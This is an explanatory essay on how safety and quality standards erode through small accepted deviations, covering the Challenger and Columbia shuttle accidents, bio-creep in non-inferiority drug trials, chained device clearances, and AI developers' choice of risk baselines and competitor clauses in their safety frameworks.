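The direction of the asymmetry can also differ within a company. At the travel retailer Aranda and colleagues studied, the further a branch's target was above the results of comparable branches, the less supervisors raised it after a surplus and the more they cut it after a shortfall. When a target was low compared with those results, they raised it more after a surplus and cut it less after a shortfall. This behavior corrects targets that have moved too far, whereas a fixed preference for raises would push all targets up.

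The 2009 survey recorded only one target revision for each company, from 2008 to 2009, so it could not show whether targets drifted over many years. Many misses in 2008 reflected the recession, which also makes the results harder to generalise. Van der Stede suspects that neither treatment can last long, though the study could not test this. Managers who keep missing difficult targets tend to lose their jobs, and profitable businesses can decline. If a weak company recovers and its owners begin to treat it as a profitable one, they will forgive shortfalls, and its target, which had been rising, will begin to fall.

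## How safety and quality standards loosen by small accepted steps

A safety limit can loosen over time if engineers keep resetting it to the worst result that did no visible harm, much as a production target gets stricter when a ministry always resets it to the factory's best result. Suppose engineers expect no wear on a part, find 1 mm of wear after a safe run, and decide that 1 mm is acceptable. If a later run ends safely with 2 mm of wear, they raise the limit to 2 mm, and they do not lower it again after runs with no wear.

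The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, 0.280 inches thick, to keep hot gas from escaping, with the second ring as a backup. The designers expected no hot gas to reach either ring, so any burning of a ring was a departure from the design.

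The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to the faulty design of a joint in the solid rocket boosters, which was sealed by rubber O-rings. Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not accept that early tests had revealed a serious flaw, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgment that the design was unacceptable. Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, so engineers could inspect the rings.

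| Flight | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inches deep on a ring between two segments | Flights continued without a mention in the readiness reviews |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of 0.040 inches between segments and 0.039 inches at the nozzle | Thiokol reported a technical issue, and flights continued |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Soot beyond a first ring, so gas had briefly got past it | Reviewers accepted the risk |
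| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot beyond the first ring in two joints, after the coldest launch so far | Reviewers treated the cold as exceptional and accepted the risk |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A first ring at the nozzle burned to a depth of 0.171 inches, with damage to the backup | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |

Thiokol's briefing of 2 March 1984 was the first flight readiness review to mention the damage on STS-2, according to the Commission. By then engineers had calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring had still sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing. They concluded that erosion need not delay future launches.

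The burn in an O-ring on space shuttle flight 51-B was nearly twice as deep as the calculated maximum. Engineers decided that this ring had probably never sealed properly, and that a stricter leak test would catch such cases. The explanation may have been right, but it let them keep the earlier analysis after a result that contradicted it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected to calling the remaining rubber a safety margin. If a bridge is supposed to carry a load without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The crack means the designers have misunderstood something, and the next crack may go deeper.

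The standard loosened because engineers came to accept new kinds of damage: first erosion, then soot beyond the first ring, then damage to the backup ring. Erosion between the segments did not get steadily deeper, and the deepest case before the accident was the first, on STS-2.

Vaughan found that each time, engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, studied it, and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. She concluded that most of them followed the rules and believed the joint was safe enough. The Commission put more emphasis on management, finding that as the joint problems grew in number and severity, NASA minimised them in briefings and reports.

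The remedy depends on which account is right. If managers hid a known danger, NASA needed better reporting and tougher enforcement. If engineers had gradually changed their idea of what was normal, even full reports would have contained the same reassuring conclusions. Each account could be true of different people. One objection to Vaughan's account is that she studied a case that ended in disaster. Organisations accept many deviations that never cause an accident, so studying only the fatal ones makes the practice look more dangerous than it is.

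The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees below the previous coldest launch, according to extracts from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had caused heat damage to the rings, but every colder launch had. This pattern was much harder to see in the flights with damage alone, because some of those had been warm.

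### Foam strikes on Columbia

NASA also required that the shuttle's external fuel tank shed no debris that could hit the spacecraft. But the tank lost insulating foam from the first flight onwards. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Crews repaired the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles after each landing, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

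In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle and dented part of a booster. Managers ordered a study of the cause but let the next two shuttles fly before it was finished. On the second flight, in January 2003, foam from the same area struck Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven crew members died.

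The board, which had consulted Vaughan, saw the Challenger history repeated. With every safe landing, foam loss seemed more normal. The engineers then had to prove that a strike was dangerous, although under the original requirement, NASA would have had to prove that it was safe.

### How little a run of safe flights proves

A record without failures does place an upper limit on the failure rate, but often a high one. If each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

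(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known among medical researchers in 1983.

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the risk per flight at 3/24, or 12.5%, and the exact figure is 11.7%. Twenty-four safe flights are therefore compatible with a one-in-nine chance of disaster on each flight. If the risk were one in 25, the shuttle would still have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

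Some NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000. Flight experience alone could support that figure only after about 300,000 launches without a failure. Engineers can justify a low estimate after far fewer flights if they understand how a part fails and have tested it until it breaks, but the evidence then comes from the tests rather than the flights.

The rule also assumes that all the trials carry the same risk. Safe launches in warm weather say little about a launch at 36°F. In Columbia's case, the shuttle had flown safely 87 times since Challenger, which gives an upper bound of 3.4% per flight. But investigators identified only six earlier flights on which foam had come off the area near the struts. For six trials, the exact upper bound on the chance that such a loss destroys the shuttle is 39%. (The approximation 3/n gives 50%, because it is poor for small n.)

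Reviewers learn more from a safe run if they measure how close it came to failure. When a shuttle returns safely but 0.171 inches of a 0.280-inch O-ring have burned away, the damage is a warning. Reviewers who record only the safe return will count that flight as another success.

### When each newcomer is judged against the last

Standards can also loosen through chained comparison, as they did for the buyer who accepted each batch of material up to 5% weaker than the last. If each new treatment may lose a share m of its predecessor's effect, the share left after k steps is:

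remaining effect = (1 − m)ᵏ

With m at 10%, two steps leave 81% of the original effect, five leave 59%, and ten leave 35%. With m at 50%, five steps leave only 3%. If the allowance is instead a fixed number of percentage points, the decline does not slow. A cure rate of 80% that falls 10 points at each step reaches 30% after five steps.

These figures are worst cases, in which every newcomer uses the whole allowance and passes its review. The likelihood of this depends on the review and the newcomers. The same applies when developers judge AI models against earlier ones, but researchers have studied the problem most closely in medicine.

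### Trials that accept a slightly weaker drug

When an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical. Researchers can instead run a non-inferiority trial, in which they randomly assign patients to the new drug or the existing one (the comparator) to test whether the new drug is not much worse. A small loss of effect may be acceptable if the new drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

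The tolerance in such a trial is called the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 10 percentage points of cure rate, the new drug passes when the 95% confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss of more than 10 points. A drug whose interval runs from 2 to 8 points worse would pass, even though the same result shows that it is less effective. Fleming (2008) points out in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* that "non-inferior" does not mean "at least as good".

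A drug that is worse by exactly the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing a well-run trial. If five such drugs were tested in turn, the chance of all five passing would be about one in 100 million. The greater danger comes from drugs that are worse by somewhat less than the margin, in trials with a wide margin.

Fleming calculates the odds for an antibiotic trial with 300 patients, an existing drug that cures 80%, and a margin of 15 points. An equally good new drug has a 90% chance of passing. One that cures only 70%, and so has 50% more treatment failures, still has an 18% chance. A margin of 10 points would cut the worse drug's chance to 2.5%, but the trial would need 672 patients to keep the equally good drug's chance at 90%. If the new drug is 3 points better than the existing one, 374 patients are enough.

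Drug companies therefore have a financial reason to favour wide margins. *Reserve antibiotics*, a review of approval trials, reports that regulators currently accept margins of 10 to 20 points, depending on the infection, and prefer 10.

Poorly run trials make weak drugs easier to approve. If some patients in each group take the other group's drug, the groups' results become more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, when 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

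### The fear of bio-creep

Bio-creep is a decline in effectiveness over a series of non-inferiority trials, when each slightly weaker drug becomes the comparator for the next. Fleming illustrates the danger with drugs for patients with a fever, a low white blood cell count and a possible fungal infection. Regulators approved the first drug in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. A second drug matched it, with a success rate of 49% for both.

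A third drug, voriconazole, then succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second. The confidence interval put voriconazole's success rate between 0.1 and 12 percentage points lower. In 2001, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that this was not adequate evidence of effectiveness for this use. With a margin of 15 or 20 points, voriconazole would have passed and could have become the comparator for a fourth drug. Because the committee stopped the chain, the case shows only how bio-creep could happen.

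The second drug's success rate fell from 49% to 30.1% between the two trials partly because researchers had changed the definition of a persistent fever. Non-inferiority trials usually assume that the comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier trials against placebo, which is called the constancy assumption. The assumption can fail if bacteria become resistant, other care improves, or different kinds of patients take part.

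Suppose an old drug saved 20 lives per 1,000 patients in its original trial, and a new drug must save at least 10. If the old drug saves only 10 by the time of the new trial, a new drug that saves nobody will save 10 fewer lives than the old one. Researchers who still assume the old drug saves 20 will conclude that the new drug saves the required 10.

Bio-creep is hard to detect because once researchers stop comparing new drugs with placebo, nobody measures their total effect directly. Fleming notes that by 2007, after generations of non-inferiority trials, the FDA had approved more than a dozen antibiotics each for acute ear infections, sinus infections and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Many of these infections clear up without treatment, so two useless drugs would produce similar results. The antibiotics may have lost effectiveness from one generation to the next, or the first ones may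 never have helped much.

### Simulated chains of trials

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of 11 trials in which they knew the true effect of every drug, running 1,000 chains for each set of conditions. In the first trial, patients on placebo suffered the outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. Each of the next ten trials tested a new drug, which had to preserve at least half of the comparator's effect. A drug that passed replaced the comparator only if its estimated effect was also larger.

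Everson-Stewart and Emerson called a drug ineffective if the placebo rate was no more than 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and harmful if patients did worse on it than on placebo. They varied how good the new drugs were on average and how much they differed from one another. The table gives the highest rates they found across nine such combinations, in trials that stopped after 100 outcomes.

| Conditions | Chains with an ineffective drug approved | Chains with a harmful drug approved |
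|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| It falls, and new drugs resemble the current comparator or are somewhat weaker | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| As above, and researchers ignore uncertainty about the comparator | 44.0% | 35.9% |

When effects were constant, bio-creep was rare in most combinations. The 6% figure came from the most pessimistic assumption about new drugs, an average placebo-to-drug ratio of only 1.17. In a more moderate case, with an average of 1.36, an ineffective drug was approved in 0.6% of chains and a harmful drug in none. The comparator's effect fluctuated without a trend, and its median was still 1.5 after the last trial.

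Larger trials helped much less when the comparator's effect was changing. Raising the number of outcomes from 100 to 500 cut the worst rate of ineffective approvals from 6.0% to 1.0% when effects were constant, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when fewer patients could benefit over time. A larger trial measures the difference between two drugs more precisely, but it does not correct an outdated estimate of the comparator's effect.

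The first trial also affected the rest of the chain. In one set of chains, those that later approved an ineffective drug had begun with an average estimate of 1.93 for the first drug's ratio, compared with 1.74 in the others. The true value was no more than 1.5. Only a successful first trial can start a chain, and successful small trials tend to have been lucky, so later results tend to regress to the mean, as they do after a factory's record year. Ineffective drugs were approved late in the chain, at a median of the ninth trial and never before the fifth.

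### Why a second simulation was less reassuring

In *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015) found that the risk of approving inadequate drugs may be great even when the comparator's effect stays constant. They had antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia in mind. For a disease this serious, a drug that beats placebo can still do harm, because some patients will receive it instead of the best available treatment. They therefore counted a drug as a failure if it preserved too little of the comparator's effect.

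Much of the disagreement comes from this stricter definition. In the 2010 simulation's moderate case, nearly every approved drug beat placebo by more than the minimum, but about 5% of approved drugs preserved less than half of the first drug's effect. A regulator who wants to keep useless drugs off the market might accept that outcome, but a doctor treating pneumonia might not.

Odem-Davis and Fleming identified three causes that researchers can control: the choice of comparator, the size of the margin, and overestimation of the comparator's effect. They recommended always using the best available treatment as the comparator. The margin should depend on that treatment's estimated effect, with allowances for uncertainty and likely bias.

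Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that the choice of comparator made little difference. When they switched from the drug with the highest estimated effect to the one against which an ineffective drug was most likely to pass, the worst rate of ineffective approvals stayed at 6.0%, and that of harmful approvals rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. A weak comparator is easier to match, but in their simulation it also came with a narrower margin, because a new drug had to preserve half of the comparator's effect. A margin of 10 points for every comparator would remove this protection, and using the best treatment as the comparator would matter more.

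### Setting the margin from the effect over placebo

Fleming explains how to set such a margin using a trial of bivalirudin, a drug that prevents blood clots during procedures to open blocked heart arteries. In earlier trials, the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure were 1.82 times as high without the existing drug as with it (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.32). Fleming takes the lower, more cautious end of that interval, 1.40, as the point at which a new drug would be no better than placebo. To preserve half the effect, he sets the margin at the square root of 1.40, about 1.19, because odds ratios multiply.

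In the trial of nearly 6,000 patients, the estimated odds of a bad outcome were 1.09 times as high on bivalirudin as on the existing drug, with an upper limit of 1.32. Bivalirudin therefore passed the test of being better than placebo but failed the test of preserving half the existing drug's benefit. Fleming also weighed the reduction in bleeding against the increase in heart attacks. At the margin of 1.19, patients on bivalirudin would have about 1.7 fewer major bleeds per 100 patients but 1.25 more heart attacks, which do permanent damage.

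Requiring each new product to preserve half of its comparator's effect limits the loss at each step, but not the total loss over several steps. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes, 2025) discusses an injection that prevents an estimated 92.8% of HIV infections in women in sub-Saharan Africa. A new product that preserved half of that effect, on the logarithmic scale statisticians use, would prevent 73.2%. If that product became the comparator and the next one kept half of its effect, protection would fall to 48%, and then to 28% after a third step.

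Olivas-Martinez and colleagues consider a different test, in which a new product must prevent at least 30% of the infections expected in a hypothetical placebo group. This test permits a much larger loss of effectiveness in one step, which they justify by the value of products that are cheaper or easier to use. But the minimum stays at 30% no matter how many products follow, so the third step in the example would fail. Researchers still need to know how well the comparator works now, because they infer the new product's effect from it.

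Regulators can also limit which approved drugs serve as comparators. Fleming argues that a comparator needs reliable and repeated evidence of a substantial benefit over placebo, not just approval. Where that evidence is weak and the disease is mild, a new placebo-controlled trial may be ethical and more informative.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Many medical devices reach the US market without a clinical trial, through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Once the FDA clears the device, another manufacturer can use it as the reference for its own, forming a chain of comparisons.

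DePuy obtained clearance in this way for the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball moving in a metal cup. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's chain of references back more than five decades through 95 devices, including metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. A manufacturer could cite one earlier device for the cup and another for a different part, even if no patient had ever received the combination.

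DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010, after selling about 93,000 worldwide. Data from England and Wales indicated that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. British guidance at the time called for no more than 10% within ten years. The problem became visible when registries compared the implant's results with those of other hip implants.

Unlike a series of non-inferiority trials, the chain had no numerical margin and often no measurement of how patients fared. One badly designed cup could have caused most of the harm, so the implant's failure does not prove that quality had declined a little at each of many steps. But the clearances show that a device can pass every comparison without anyone checking whether the devices at the start of the chain worked. In 2016, the FDA began to require evidence that metal-on-metal total hips were safe and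 effective, instead of evidence that they were equivalent to an earlier device.

A similar problem can arise with heart stents and valves even when manufacturers do run trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that in many comparisons between manufacturers' devices, the new device had no clear advantage to justify a loss of effectiveness. Some of these trials allowed the new device's risk to be more than 1.5 times that of the device it was compared with.

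### When a chain does not drift

Tolerating slightly worse results allows decline but does not by itself cause it. Suppose each new treatment is equally likely to be 10% more or 10% less effective than the one before it, and reviewers accept them all. The average effect then stays the same as the original, however long the chain is. Five losses in a row would leave 59% of the original effect, but the chance of that is one in 32, the same as the chance of five gains in a row.

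Even a lenient review improves on this. If reviewers accept 90% of the better newcomers and 50% of the worse ones, about 64% of those accepted are improvements. The effect then rises by about 3% per accepted newcomer, or 15% over five. If only 16% of newcomers are better, the same review lets in so many worse ones that the effect falls to about 78% of its starting level after five. The effect stays level on average when about 36% of newcomers are better.

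In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate which new treatments would be accepted. If half of new treatments were worse than the existing ones, 36% of those accepted would be worse. If 69% of new treatments were worse, the share among accepted treatments would be 52%, and if 84% were worse, it would be 68%. The trials therefore filter out some inferior treatments, but not enough to prevent a decline if most candidates are inferior. The starting shares are assumptions, so these results do not show whether treatments are actually getting worse.

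In the 2010 simulation, Everson-Stewart and Emerson let the quality of new drugs follow that of the current comparator, while the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily. When new drugs were on average as good as the comparator and differed little from each other, an ineffective drug won approval in 0.2% of chains. This rose to 23.3% when their average effect was about 10% lower in terms of the outcome rate. When the average instead stayed at its original level, slightly below the first drug, no ineffective drug was approved. Changes in the comparator's effect thus caused bio-creep in this case only when weaker drugs also became the model for still weaker ones.

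New treatments are more likely to match their predecessors when developers are trying to make them more effective. Shorter courses, lower doses and cheaper copies of an existing treatment are less likely to match it, because their developers have other goals. The first successors to a drug may correct its obvious weaknesses, while later ones compete mainly on price or convenience. A tolerance for slightly worse results that did no harm for years can then begin to lower the standard.

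## AI risk measured against models already released

Biological attacks are so rare that AI developers have almost no data for judging whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers therefore often estimate a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this approach sensible in general, because a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities.

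In a typical test, some people attempt a task related to an attack with the model's help, and others attempt it without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests of biological, chemical and cyber risks usually compare a model's answers with what an internet search would provide. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries instead judge the likelihood and severity of harm against criteria set in advance, with a stable baseline.

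### Choosing a baseline

A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, where an attacker has only search engines, textbooks and other people. It can also compare the model with everything available on a past date, including the AI models of the time, or with its own previous model or a competitor's model already on the market. The first two baselines stay the same for every later model, but newer releases soon replace the previous or competing model.

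Suppose an attacker without AI has a 5% chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 2 percentage points. Developers A and B take turns releasing models. They accept a model if it adds no more than 3 points to the baseline.

| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Added to a world without AI | Added to what existed just after release 1 | Added to the developer's own previous model | Added to the latest model from either developer |
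|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 7% | 2 | – | – | 2 (no earlier model) |
| 2 (B) | 9% | 4 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 3 (A) | 11% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 (B) | 13% | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 (A) | 15% | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Every release passes if it is compared with the latest model from any developer, but after ten releases the attacker's chance of success has risen from 5% to 25%. If releases are compared with a world without AI, the second one fails. If each developer compares its releases only with its own previous model, release 3 fails because it is two steps more dangerous than developer A's previous model. The competitor's model is a more lenient baseline only because it is more recent.

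A developer can still release a model that fails at first. Developer B could add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, until the model adds no more than 3 percentage points to the fixed baseline. An attacker using any one model would then never have more than an 8% chance of succeeding.

The risk grows faster if the tolerance is a percentage of the current level. If each release may raise the attacker's chance by 10% of its current value, ten releases can multiply it by 2.6 and twenty by 6.7. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Its main concern is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and it rejects justifying each such release by comparison with the last. But it accepts that comparison with other available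 models can be useful for estimating how much risk a single release would add. Evaluators could estimate that increase correctly for every release without ever considering whether the total risk is acceptable.

### The case for stating the baseline

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify a baseline. They distinguish a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the already available models that enable the most risk. If developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may seem safe enough while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

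In the example, developer A could truthfully report that release 5 adds 2 points, or that it adds 10. Readers who don't know the baseline cannot tell whether two such reports contradict each other. If every developer stated its baseline and used comparable tests, an outsider could add up the increases and see that they total 10 points.

Stating the baseline would not by itself stop the total risk from rising, since a developer could openly compare each model with the previous one. Alaga and Chen therefore also recommend that developers disclose more about what drives the risk and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

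### What fixed and moving baselines cost

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's view of this choice. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper acknowledges that a fixed baseline is consistent and clear, but warns that it could hold a developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Without industry-wide or international standards, developers might be unable to keep to a fixed baseline.

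A fixed baseline also leaves out changes unrelated to AI. Suppose better laboratory equipment raises an attacker's chance of success without AI from 5% to 7%, and a new model raises it to 9%. Compared with the old baseline, the model appears to add 4 points, although AI is responsible for only 2.

A moving baseline accounts for such changes, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it can allow "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up even though none crosses a limit. A reckless developer can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

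A developer can use both fixed and moving baselines in its framework, the document that explains how it manages severe risks. Such frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it must have stronger safeguards. In June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. But its policy let it reconsider the required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. A developer can therefore measure danger against a fixed baseline and still relax the safeguards it requires.

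The Frontier Model Forum describes one compromise in which developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. This rules out small relaxations by anyone who follows it. However, equally strict safeguards on a more capable model may still leave more risk. Williams and colleagues mention a stricter principle from European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art.

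### Six developers that refer to competitors' models

As of October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. All six developers introduced the idea, or broadened an earlier version of it, between October 2024 and April 2025.

| Developer | What its framework provided as of October 2025 |
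|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels if publicly available models with weaker security had similar capabilities |
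| Meta | A model met the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described relaxing their protections in response to other models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead used comparison to help decide whether a model was dangerous. Amazon's framework gave internet search as an example of an existing tool. Williams and colleagues say only that the term might include other developers' models.

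Suppose two models are on the market and either one is enough for an attack. If Meta's framework is applied literally, neither model meets the critical threshold, because the attack could be carried out with the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies its test in practice.

A similar problem arises in liability law. Suppose someone has worked in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. An AI developer that recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards because of a competitor might have a particularly weak defence, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

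Some of these clauses have changed or may soon change. Anthropic's comes from the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI's comes from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, the company described that framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published that September, applied the framework to Astra, the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

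Google DeepMind's clause comes from the version of its framework that *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced in September 2025. The company updated that announcement in April 2026. The clauses of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon date from February 2025. The table therefore shows the clauses as they stood in October 2025 and may not match what each company now promises.

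### When matching a weaker rival adds no risk

Suppose a competitor's model has no safeguards and gives attackers a 15% chance of success. Developer A's model is equally capable, but its safeguards reduce that chance to 8%. If every attacker uses the competitor's model, A's safeguards prevent no attacks, but they still cost money and may block legitimate requests.

OpenAI's framework stated that a competitor's unprotected model would limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. Anthropic's policy described the extra risk from lowering its safeguards in that situation as "small". Google DeepMind made the similar point that some measures work best when the whole industry adopts them.

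Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitively reasonable. They suspect that developers also worry about falling behind, although none of the frameworks gives this as a reason. Safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and early precautions can prepare a company for later regulation.

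Lowering safeguards against deliberate misuse to a competitor's level leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions always hold. An attacker may know only the most popular model. A model that runs on the attacker's own computers may also be harder to use than one available through a website.

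In the example, suppose only 60% of attackers use the competitor's unprotected model and 40% use A's. The average chance of success is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 8% = 12.2%. If A drops its safeguards, the average rises to 15%, so the safeguards were useful even though a more dangerous model was freely available.

The condition that attackers gain nothing from combining models seems the least likely to hold. Williams and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how attackers can combine models that are individually safe. One model may be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it.

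The argument fits accidents even less well, because harm usually grows with the number of users. Suppose models without safeguards against a certain kind of dangerous health advice give it once in every million conversations. A competitor with 10 million conversations a month gives such advice about 10 times. If a developer with 100 million conversations a month removes the same safeguards, it adds about 100 cases, for a monthly total of about 110, and the competitor's earlier decision does nothing to reduce that added harm.

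The same objection applies to the risk that humans lose control of an AI system. If two models each independently have a 1% chance of causing this, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. With ten models, it is 9.6%. The total risk grows even if each developer compares its model with a world without AI, because each model on its own adds only 1 percentage point. A fixed baseline for each model therefore does not control the total unless someone also adds up the risks.

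### Checking a competitor's safeguards

A developer that wants to rely on a competitor's weaker safeguards first has to show that the competitor's model is as capable as its own. Capability is difficult to establish even for a developer's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

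The developer then has to judge the competitor's safeguards, some of which the competitor may keep secret. Testing the model from outside may not reveal how the competitor filtered the training data or monitors users. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own safeguards.

OpenAI has since acknowledged part of this problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. It gave this as an example of the safety decisions it must make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

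Assessing several competitors makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose five competitors' models are equally safe, and a developer's assessment of each contains random error. On average, the model that looks least safe will appear worse than it is by 1.16 standard deviations of that error. The best of several years overstates a factory's normal output for the same reason. A developer that responds to the competitor that looks least safe will therefore often be responding partly to its own assessment error, and commercial pressure could add to the bias.

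OpenAI's clause contained limits that address these problems. To lower its safeguards, the company had to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released such a model and conclude that the change would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also had to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

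### Two ways standards could erode

Williams and colleagues argue that standards could fall even if developers assessed each other perfectly. One careless developer could set off a race to the bottom, in which the others quickly lower their safeguards to stay competitive and the least responsible company in effect sets the industry's standard.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's slows a race to weaken safeguards but does not prevent it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 60%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 61% and still keep this promise, though the other limits might stop it. If the competitor then dropped to 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41%. If two developers both made the promise, they could not push each other's safeguards lower, because each would have to stay above the other. A third company that had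 made no such promise could still lead both to weaken their safeguards.

Standards could also fall gradually if several developers each make a change that adds a little risk and nobody notices the total, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. OpenAI's limit on a "meaningful" increase would not necessarily prevent this. If the company considers 1 point of risk too small to be meaningful and measures each increase from the current level, five adjustments could add 5 points. The rule would limit the total only if the company measured all five from the same starting point.

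So far, this case rests on argument. Williams and colleagues, Alaga and Chen, and the Frontier Model Forum describe what could happen, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says only that shifting baselines "may enable" an undetected rise in risk. None of these works measures whether standards have drifted. The GovAI brief reports no case in which a developer lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, and it describes the practice as underexplored in academic research.

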